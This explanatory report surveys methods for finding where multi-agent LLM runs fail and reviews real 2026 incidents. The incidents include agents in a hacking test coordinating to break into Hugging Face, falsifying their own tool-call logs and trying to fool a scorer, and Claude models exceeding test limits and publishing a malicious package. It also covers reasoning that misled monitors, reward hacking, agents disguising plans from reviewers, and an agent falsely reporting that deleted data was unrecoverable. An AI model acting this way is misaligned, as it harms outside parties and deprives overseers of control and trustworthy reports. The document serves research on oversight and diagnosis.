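| Who&When, hand-designed | GPT-5.1 | 3% | 24% | 22% |

On AgentErrata, GPT-4o with AgentScope did about ten times as well as the newer GPT-5.1 did when it read the whole transcript at once. The gap comes from the method, since GPT-5.1 also rose to 31% with AgentScope. But the researchers had inserted the same ten types of failure that AgentScope checks for, which gives AgentScope an advantage. On Who&When, AgentScope helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1 did no better with it than when reading the transcript step by step.

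Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels. AgentScope looks for the failure that did the most damage, whereas the labels in Who&When usually mark the first mistake. In the cases they reviewed, GPT-5.1 often chose a later step in the same chain of events.

### Errors that researchers insert

Inserting an error into a successful run gives a more certain label for the faulty step, because the researchers know what they changed. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs of this kind. Its developers kept an inserted error only if it made the run fail (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' all-at-once judges found the faulty step in 68% to 72% of cases, and DeFA found it in 76% to 80%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because judges already score close to the maximum on them.

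These scores may not carry over to natural failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads each step's reasoning separately and can't compare it with earlier steps. It still picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning. In one of them, ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning almost always stops right after the inserted error, so the last step with any reasoning is the faulty one 99.7% of the time.

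Xu and Gao fine-tuned judges on the ALFAgent labels, and these judges scored at least 99.7%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9. The fine-tuned judges had evidently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A classifier that read only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. The classifier scored higher on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but much lower on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). A developer comparing only the overall scores would not see that only GPT-4.1 would be much use on real failures.

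Much of the diagnosis also remains after the step is found. On the Who&When Pro runs, DeFA named the right type of error in only 34% to 41% of cases, about half as often as it found the right step. Even a correct type, such as "hallucination", doesn't explain why the agent made the error.

### Asking the agents that took part

Most of these judges read transcripts of runs they took no part in. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents themselves judge who was at fault. In the full procedure, each agent reviews its own actions and those of the others, reads the others' reports, questions them and votes privately. A program then combines the votes. For comparison, a single evaluator running on the same model reads the whole transcript at once. Both methods have to name the responsible agent, which is easier than naming the step.

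The researchers also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones helped. The table gives accuracy on 121 algorithm-generated Who&When runs:

| Model | Single evaluator | Full procedure | Self-assessment, then vote | Vote without self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 57.9% | 55.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 50.4% | 49.6% | 50.4% |

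The full procedure beat the single evaluator with all three models, but so did an immediate vote without any self-assessment. On these runs, the benefit therefore came from combining several votes, perhaps helped by giving each voter its own agent's view of the transcript. Privileged access can't explain it, because GPT-4o had produced the original runs and the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models were reviewing another model's behavior.

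The study has no condition that combines votes from several outside evaluators, so it doesn't show that the voters need to take the agents' roles. The scoring also favours the vote, because each run has exactly one agent at fault and the combined verdict always names exactly one, while the single evaluator can name several or none and be marked wrong. Deng and colleagues' all-at-once judges named the right agent in about 62% of Who&When runs, which is higher than any figure in the table, but they used other models and all 184 runs.

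Self-assessment did help in two other tests, where researchers inserted faults into a simulated rehabilitation clinic and a stock-trading system. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 32% to 63% in the clinic and GPT-OSS 20B's from 37% to 67% in the trading system. GPT-OSS 20B's agents blamed an average of 7.6 of the trading system's 15 components before writing a report, but most blamed one or none afterwards. This suggests that writing a report made the agents commit to an answer, and it might help an outside evaluator do the same.

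In the trading system, sharing the reports before the vote lowered accuracy by 49 points with two of the models, because it made the agents' errors less independent. Most reports mentioned a harmless oddity, a data feed that gave financial results from the future. After reading them, many agents still voted for the agent at fault but also voted for the analyst who used that feed, and these extra votes decided the outcome.

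### What a judge's activations contain

When a judge model names the wrong step, its activations may still contain information that identifies the right one. Zheng and colleagues tested this on their seven small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). They recorded a model's activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe to recognize the steps that annotators had labelled as decisive. On new runs, they took the step that the probe scored highest as its answer.

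The probes were more accurate than the best of three prompting strategies for every model and both kinds of run. With Qwen2.5-7B on the algorithm-generated runs, the probe found the failing step in 47.6% of cases and the best prompt in 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers.

Their remedy, called grafting, works on attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has three steps:

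1. Use labelled runs to find "locator" heads, which attend most to the failing step when the model is about to answer.
2. Find "writer" heads, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives.
3. On a new run, let the locator heads vote for a step, then alter the writer heads' activations to favour that step's number.

Grafting beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and kind of run. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 14.3% to 30.2% on the algorithm-generated runs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on runs from the hand-designed system.

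The gap between probe and prompt overstates how much information the models had about the mistakes. As in the earlier comparison of probes with models' own verdicts, only the probe had labelled examples, so it may have learned what mistakes in this benchmark usually look like. Xu and Gao's classifier shows how well such cues can identify errors, at least inserted ones. Grafting is stronger evidence because it uses the model's own attention to the new transcript, though the researchers also needed labels to choose the attention heads.

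The practical benefit is also limited so far, because leading models given a simple prompt found the step about as often as the best probe on a small model. Zheng and colleagues could not examine the leading models' activations, so the study does not show whether those activations also contain information about the error that is missing from the models' answers.

### How reliable the human labels are

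All the Who&When scores measure agreement with the annotators, who were uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels and initially disagreed on about 20%, according to Ma and colleagues. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs, they considered the label doubtful in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 7% of those 14 runs, compared with 53% of the other 15. Some of its apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable answers.

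The doubtful cases had three causes, which sometimes overlapped. In nine, the agents had abandoned one plan and started another, so each attempt had its own decisive mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one agent told another to click a control that didn't exist, and the second agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

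Bi and colleagues describe another disputed label. At step 4, a web-browsing agent retrieved a page of search results without extracting the details it needed. The annotators marked this as the mistake, although the agent could still have succeeded. At steps 11 and 15, it was clicking the same page repeatedly, and a content filter finally ended the run.

Disputes about which step went wrong arise partly because people are asking different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the step where a run first went wrong and the step whose correction would have saved it. An investigator may want the first to find the cause of the failure, or the second to repair it.

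Even with more careful annotation, people disagree about where a run went wrong. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in debugging agent systems independently labelled failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. With labels like these, we can't expect a judge to score near 100%, and a difference of a few points between two judges means little.

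### Changing the step and replaying the run

Replaying a run avoids the need for a label marking the faulty step. Ma and colleagues' tool, DoVer, divides a failed run into attempts and asks a model for a hypothesis about the likely mistake in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and reruns the agents from there three times. DoVer counts the hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two replays but made little or no progress.

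| Tasks | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the model had attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. A judge that only reads transcripts could have given the same wrong diagnosis, with no rerun to expose it.

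Most inconclusive results happened because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. In one case, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers added a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

A successful replay is good evidence that changing the step can save the run, but weaker evidence that the step caused the failure. Better instructions may help an agent get around a problem that began earlier, and some runs would succeed on a second try without any edit. Ma and colleagues found that any of several edits could save the same run, which is another reason to doubt that every failure has a single decisive step.

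Testing every step of a long run this way takes a lot of compute. Zhu and colleagues reduce this by finding a successful run of the same task and testing only the steps where the failed run differs from it. AgenTracer's developers instead used replays and inserted errors to label failed runs in advance, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that they trained Qwen3-8B on about 2,500 of them. The resulting model predicts the decisive step from a transcript alone, but its prediction is an untested hypothesis, and training on inserted errors may teach it the cues that misled Xu and Gao's judges.

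Developers can also replay a run to check a repair. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that diagnoses a failed workflow, changes its prompts, settings or structure, and runs it again. The tool repaired 71.3% of the failures collected from three commercial platforms.

All these replays require restoring the agents to an earlier state, including what they had read and which pages they had open. The published Who&When transcripts contain only the agents' messages, so DoVer had to rerun the tasks and collect new failures before it could test any diagnosis.

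## Investigations of real incidents

After a real incident, investigators often can't replay the run, because outside systems have changed or the model is no longer available. They have to rely on records, which may be too long for people to read. Both problems arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

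Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside account of what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading.

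### The attack and its possible causes

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

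Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible to solve in the intended way. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

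One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and then decided to continue. This suggests two causes, the impossible task and the example of other agents. OpenAI's figures support the first cause. They also show that agents allowed more reasoning joined the message board more often, so persistence may have mattered too.

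The two reports differ on what the agents were seeking from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. For part of their evidence, an AI analyst tagged the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or runs for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully, and they think the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

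A rerun in which the agents get a full description of the scorer could help separate the two explanations. The description should make an attack less likely if the agents attacked to learn about the scorer, but make little difference if they wanted solutions. Nobody can run this test on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

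In one later experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but the experiment changed the prompt and the software together, so it doesn't show which mattered. Instructions to stay within bounds might also suppress the behaviour without removing its cause.

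### What GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. The investigators had Sol search all of them for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each search, Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent running on Sol then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample, and wrote a report.

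The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but passages often made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to trust Sol on much of the material.

Some of the errors concerned basic facts. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed that agents had falsified records of their own actions. A later search for these falsified records found 96 affected transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

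Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's account did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, which Wijk and colleagues call substantially misleading.

A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first account may have overstated the problem, because the agent under investigation had approval from the message board and, for all it knew, from the repository's owner. The message board approval came from other agents, which had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

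Sol did much better on questions with answers that someone could check. To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the transcript in which each one originated. It found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and the likely author of six others. Agents also helped to estimate when each action took place, since the transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times. In about 139,000 tests against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds. (The tests favoured stretches with many known times, so estimates elsewhere may be worse.)

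Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes. But they had only days, and they write that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

### Why Sol was lenient

Sol may take any agent's account at face value, or it may favour agents from its own developer. It may also have misled the investigators on purpose. They could not rule this out, because Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. They noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one.

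They would have needed another developer's model for comparison to detect favouritism. The only models they name in the analysis are both from OpenAI, Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Terra sorted messages by topic.

Hugging Face did use another developer's model, but to establish what the attackers had done rather than to judge the agents' motives. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff gave GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The analysis took hours instead of days to reconstruct the sequence of events and identify the credentials involved. The log recorded the attackers' actions without the agents' reasoning, so the results can't show whether GLM-5.2 would have judged the agents' motives more strictly than Sol did.

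The company had first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with Sol until OpenAI let them use it without its cybersecurity filters. An investigator who wants a second opinion on an attack may therefore need an open model or another developer's cooperation.

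To test whether Sol favours OpenAI's models or accepts any agent's account too readily, researchers could give Sol and a similarly capable outside model the same transcripts, some from OpenAI's agents and some from another developer's. Favouritism should make Sol more lenient than the outside model only towards OpenAI's agents, while a general readiness to accept agents' accounts should make it lenient towards both groups. Self-attribution bias should matter little here, since Sol received the transcripts as material to review. Even a stricter outside model could repeat some of Sol's mistakes, because models from different developers tend to make correlated errors.

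The investigators also suspect that Sol's reports may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Credulity explains this slightly better than protectiveness does. If Sol accepted the agents' excuses, it might also have accepted their excited accounts of breakthroughs, whereas a model protecting the agents would have had reason to play down the scale of the operation. This is only suggestive, because nobody measured either tendency.

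### Gaps and false entries in the records

Incomplete records limited what the investigators could learn, however well they read them. During their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Many messages contained the term PHASEONE, which the investigators took for a stage in a joint project. On their third visit, with a much fuller set of transcripts, they learned that PHASEONE was one of the main organisers, an agent that had given others hundreds of assignments.

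The fuller set still lacked almost a tenth of the agents' activity on the message board. Some transcripts appear to stop early, and others lost sections when an agent's computing environment reset.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified surviving entries that recorded the results of their own tool calls. They were developing a way to make their solutions look honest to the scorer. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but a skilful forgery would be hard to find.

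OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

The agents do not seem to have falsified their chains of thought. A search found no evidence that any of them planned to, and many wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. This makes their reasoning useful evidence, but even unfalsified reasoning can give the wrong cause.

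### When the agent's own account misleads

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

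Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that help justify the model's own actions. Recklessness means continuing to attempt a task even when this could cause harm.

To test the first diagnosis, Anthropic had the models continue from points in the original transcripts under altered conditions. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. With clearer signs that the environment was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

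A second test used tool outputs from a run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside computers installed. Anthropic showed these outputs, without their context, to fresh instances of the same model, which judged them to come from real systems in 79% of cases. During the run, the model had treated them as real in 1% of its actions. It attributed them to a simulation in 72% and did not address whether they were real in 27%.

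Those figures aren't directly comparable. The fresh instances had to say whether the outputs were real, a question nobody had asked during the run, and the run's prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access. Part of the gap may therefore come from this false information rather than from bias. Still, the comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence outside the conversation.

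Mythos 5's answers about the risk also depended on when and how Anthropic asked. The model acknowledged the risk just after deciding to publish the package, but did so less and less as the run continued. It acknowledged more when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The chain of thought also misled Anthropic's monitoring. An automated monitor for reckless behaviour flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. With the reasoning visible, the monitor apparently treated the claim that nothing in the environment was real as true. Favouritism alone can't explain the difference, because the monitor was reviewing the same agent both times.

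The reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts may have persuaded Sol in the same way. Investigators could test this by giving Sol the transcripts without the reasoning, but that would also remove the most direct evidence of the agents' motives.

Agents can be wrong about simpler things than their own motives. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function, and it worked. The agent may simply have lacked information about what the function could do, but a user who believed the agent would have given up on the data. One case can't show how often agents give false reports. Lemkin discovered this error because he could test the agent's claim. An agent's stated reason for its actions is much harder to check.

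### Causes in the training records

The July transcripts couldn't show how the models had come to behave as they did, so OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs for earlier signs of the same behaviour. During training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

OpenAI found several cases in which training had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to read the library, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was using, changed the time and was also rewarded. Rewards like these make a model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that out-of-bounds probing rose during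 one of the runs behind the research model.

The message board also had precedents. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in shared storage, at first to ask for missing files. The research model trained during this period, and in one of its training runs the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of approved exercises in which agents benefited from working together.

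This history makes the attack easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the rewards caused it. A model becomes more capable during training, so it may find more ways to cheat even without learning to prefer cheating. To test this, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without rewarding cheating and see whether it behaved better. The company also knew what it was looking for, which helps find relevant examples but makes it easier to give them too much weight.

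OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much more harmless habit in greater detail, explaining why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The first clue to the cause was that the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. It produced about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

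The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit. To look for a cause in training, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with the creatures higher. Comparing outputs for the same task ruled out the possibility that the reward merely favoured tasks in which goblins come up naturally.

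The reward applied only to the Nerdy style, yet goblins also appeared in other conversations. So the researchers tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Reusing model outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit, and the researchers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

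OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. A model trained entirely after those changes would be a good test of the diagnosis. GPT-5.5 isn't, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. This is what one would expect if the cause lay in its training and not in the instructions.

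Models don't normally see their rewards as text, so GPT-5.5 could at best have guessed at this explanation. Codex helped to find it by analysing data, including counts of the word "goblin" that anyone can repeat. Sol's task required more judgment, because it had to decide whether an agent cheated or merely found a clever shortcut. OpenAI acknowledges that this boundary is difficult to draw, so its figures on cheating depend more than the word counts do on who or what labelled the runs.

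### What a root-cause investigation needs

OpenAI could trace where the goblins came from because it had access to its own rewards and training data. Outside investigators usually don't have that access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes what METR said they would need. The table compares this access with what Wijk and colleagues had.

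| Access METR asks for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and reproducing the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
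| Running AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For more thorough work, removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |

Running the models would let investigators change the prompt, for example by describing the scorer to the agents, and see whether the behavior changes. Ablation similarly tests for causes in training by removing training data, but it is much more expensive because a model has to be retrained for each test. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

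METR also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or review them in depth. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their work, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic used an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts to look for incidents like those it disclosed in July. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the company noticed them only while gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

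## Consequences for automated alignment research

Developers use AI for investigations because there is too much for people to read. They have also begun to use it for repairs. Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, can then run as a loop in which AI systems do most of the work. The target may share a family with any of the models that work on it, or may even do the work itself:

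| Step | What happens | Risk if the target's own model or family does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A model reads transcripts or questions the target, and flags failures | It overlooks mistakes it would make itself |
| Diagnose | A model proposes a cause | It believes the target's reasoning, or shares its wrong assumption |
| Propose | A model writes training examples or changes the training method | It builds the fix on its own wrong diagnosis |
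| Test | A model judges whether the changed target behaves better | It passes the failures it overlooked before |
| Train | The developer trains the target on the accepted fixes | The new model may do the other steps in the next round, with the same blind spots |

If one model fills every role, a mistake that it can't recognize can pass through the whole loop without anyone objecting.

### What developers already automate

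OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs, a task close to the first step of the loop. The agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

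eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did little high-level planning.

Anthropic has tried automating alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias, with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance lost to the weak supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared in production.

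*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives the most detailed account. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures, including deception and flattery, with three to five benchmarks for each. The agents proposed training methods, trained small open models for about 30 minutes at a time, and used the scores to choose what to try next. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

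The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers who proposed rival methods earned $150. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people made proposals, but the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

The targets in this study came from developers other than Anthropic, but Claude models did most of the other work. Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed their code and looked for cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded the final audits with the testing tool Petri. The results don't depend only on Claude's judgment, because people chose the failures and the benchmarks, and some of the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules.

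Diagnosis was hardly a separate step in the study. Each agent had to write down the motivation for a method before training, but nobody tested whether the agent had identified the cause of the failure, and methods were selected by their scores. The study therefore shows that agents can reduce a failure they can measure, which they can do without knowing why it happens.

A smaller experiment came closer to self-repair. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score, whereas the main study used Petri only as a final test and not to choose methods. The 65% is therefore weaker evidence of a general improvement.

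Favouritism among Claude models can't easily explain why the two versions of Opus scored so similarly, because it should have raised both scores. Shared blind spots are a bigger concern, because if Claude models did the grading, as in the main study, a failure that none of them recognizes would be missing from both scores.

### Better scores without a better model

A fix can remove the form of a failure that a test measures and leave other forms in place. Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents just one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks for the same failure. The negative figure means that the training made the model worse on that benchmark.

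Models can also avoid harmful answers by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on GLM-4-32B, the version with the best safety score, 48.02, refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers rejected it. The best version that passed all their checks scored 21.61. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much. Without the refusal check, the loop would have selected a less useful model, and the reported safety gain would have been larger.

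The agents also cheated sometimes. Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts. In 26 of them, the agent ran the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some did more than one). None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts.

Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of agents that also ran on Opus 4.8, so the 39 cases are only those that this model could recognize. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat. However, a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's did.

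### A loop with an outside diagnostician

A customer-service system called CARE keeps the target out of the diagnosis. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how the food-delivery service Keeta used it to develop a replacement for GPT-5.4. The replacement, CARE-31B, is a smaller model built on Google's Gemma. It learns from its own failures, but a leading model from another developer finds and diagnoses them, because the researchers expect a model that diagnoses itself to reinforce its own errors. Each round has six steps:

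1. The outside model screens CARE-31B's conversations with customers. It selects the most suspicious ones for analysis, along with borderline cases and a sample of rare or seemingly harmless ones.
2. It analyses each selected conversation, and a separate reviewer challenges the analysis. Neither can see which model version produced the conversation or how anyone rated it before.
3. For each confirmed failure, it looks for the cause in the model, the company's instructions, the tools, the inspection itself or the infrastructure. Where possible, it replays the case and changes one of these at a time. If it can't isolate the cause, it can record the cause as unknown, and the case doesn't go into training.
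4. If the model was at fault, GPT-5.6 Sol corrects the first wrong decision, using only what CARE-31B could have known at that point. An independent verifier checks the correction.
5. CARE-31B responds again at the same point. Training moves its word probabilities towards those of a copy that has read the diagnosis and the correction.
6. The new version has to match or beat the old one in offline tests. It then serves customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person decides whether to adopt it.

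Finding the cause of a failure matters because different causes need different fixes. If a tool returns the wrong order status, for example, training the model to give another answer would only teach it to work around the broken tool.

The table shows the results of five rounds. The offline figures come from 559 simulated conversations, and the last column compares customers' ratings with those of GPT-5.4 over the same period.

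| Version | Confirmed failures | Simulated cases passed | Customer satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 6.42% | 93.00% | −4.57 |
| Round 1 | 4.35% | 93.12% | −8.02 |
| Round 2 | 4.72% | 94.58% | −4.87 |
| Round 3 | 4.47% | 95.30% | −3.13 |
| Round 4 | 4.11% | 95.17% | +0.34 |
| Round 5 | 1.97% | 94.10% | +1.73 |

Jiang and colleagues call the rate of confirmed failures a lower bound because the inspection can miss failures. The same procedure also selected the failures used for training, though from different conversations, so CARE-31B may have learned mainly to avoid the failures that the procedure detects.

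Customers' ratings don't depend on the inspection, and they suggest the service improved. Ratings for the last two versions did not differ significantly from those for GPT-5.4. But after the first round, confirmed failures fell by a third while the satisfaction gap widened. There were few ratings at that stage, so this may be chance.

The failure rate can be misleading by itself. One discarded version, trained with a different method on pairs of wrong and corrected replies, learned to hand customers to a human in its first turn. Its rate of confirmed failures was only 1.88% because it made so few decisions that could be wrong, but it passed just 15.1% of the simulated cases.

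CARE acknowledges that wrong diagnoses carry over into training but doesn't report how often its diagnoses are right. The results support the system as a whole but can't show how much of the improvement came from correct diagnosis.

### How repeated repair changes the remaining failures

Suppose a model has 100 failures and the diagnostician can see 80 of them. Each round of repair fixes half of the visible failures and none of the hidden ones.

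| After round | Visible failures | Invisible failures | Total | Invisible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
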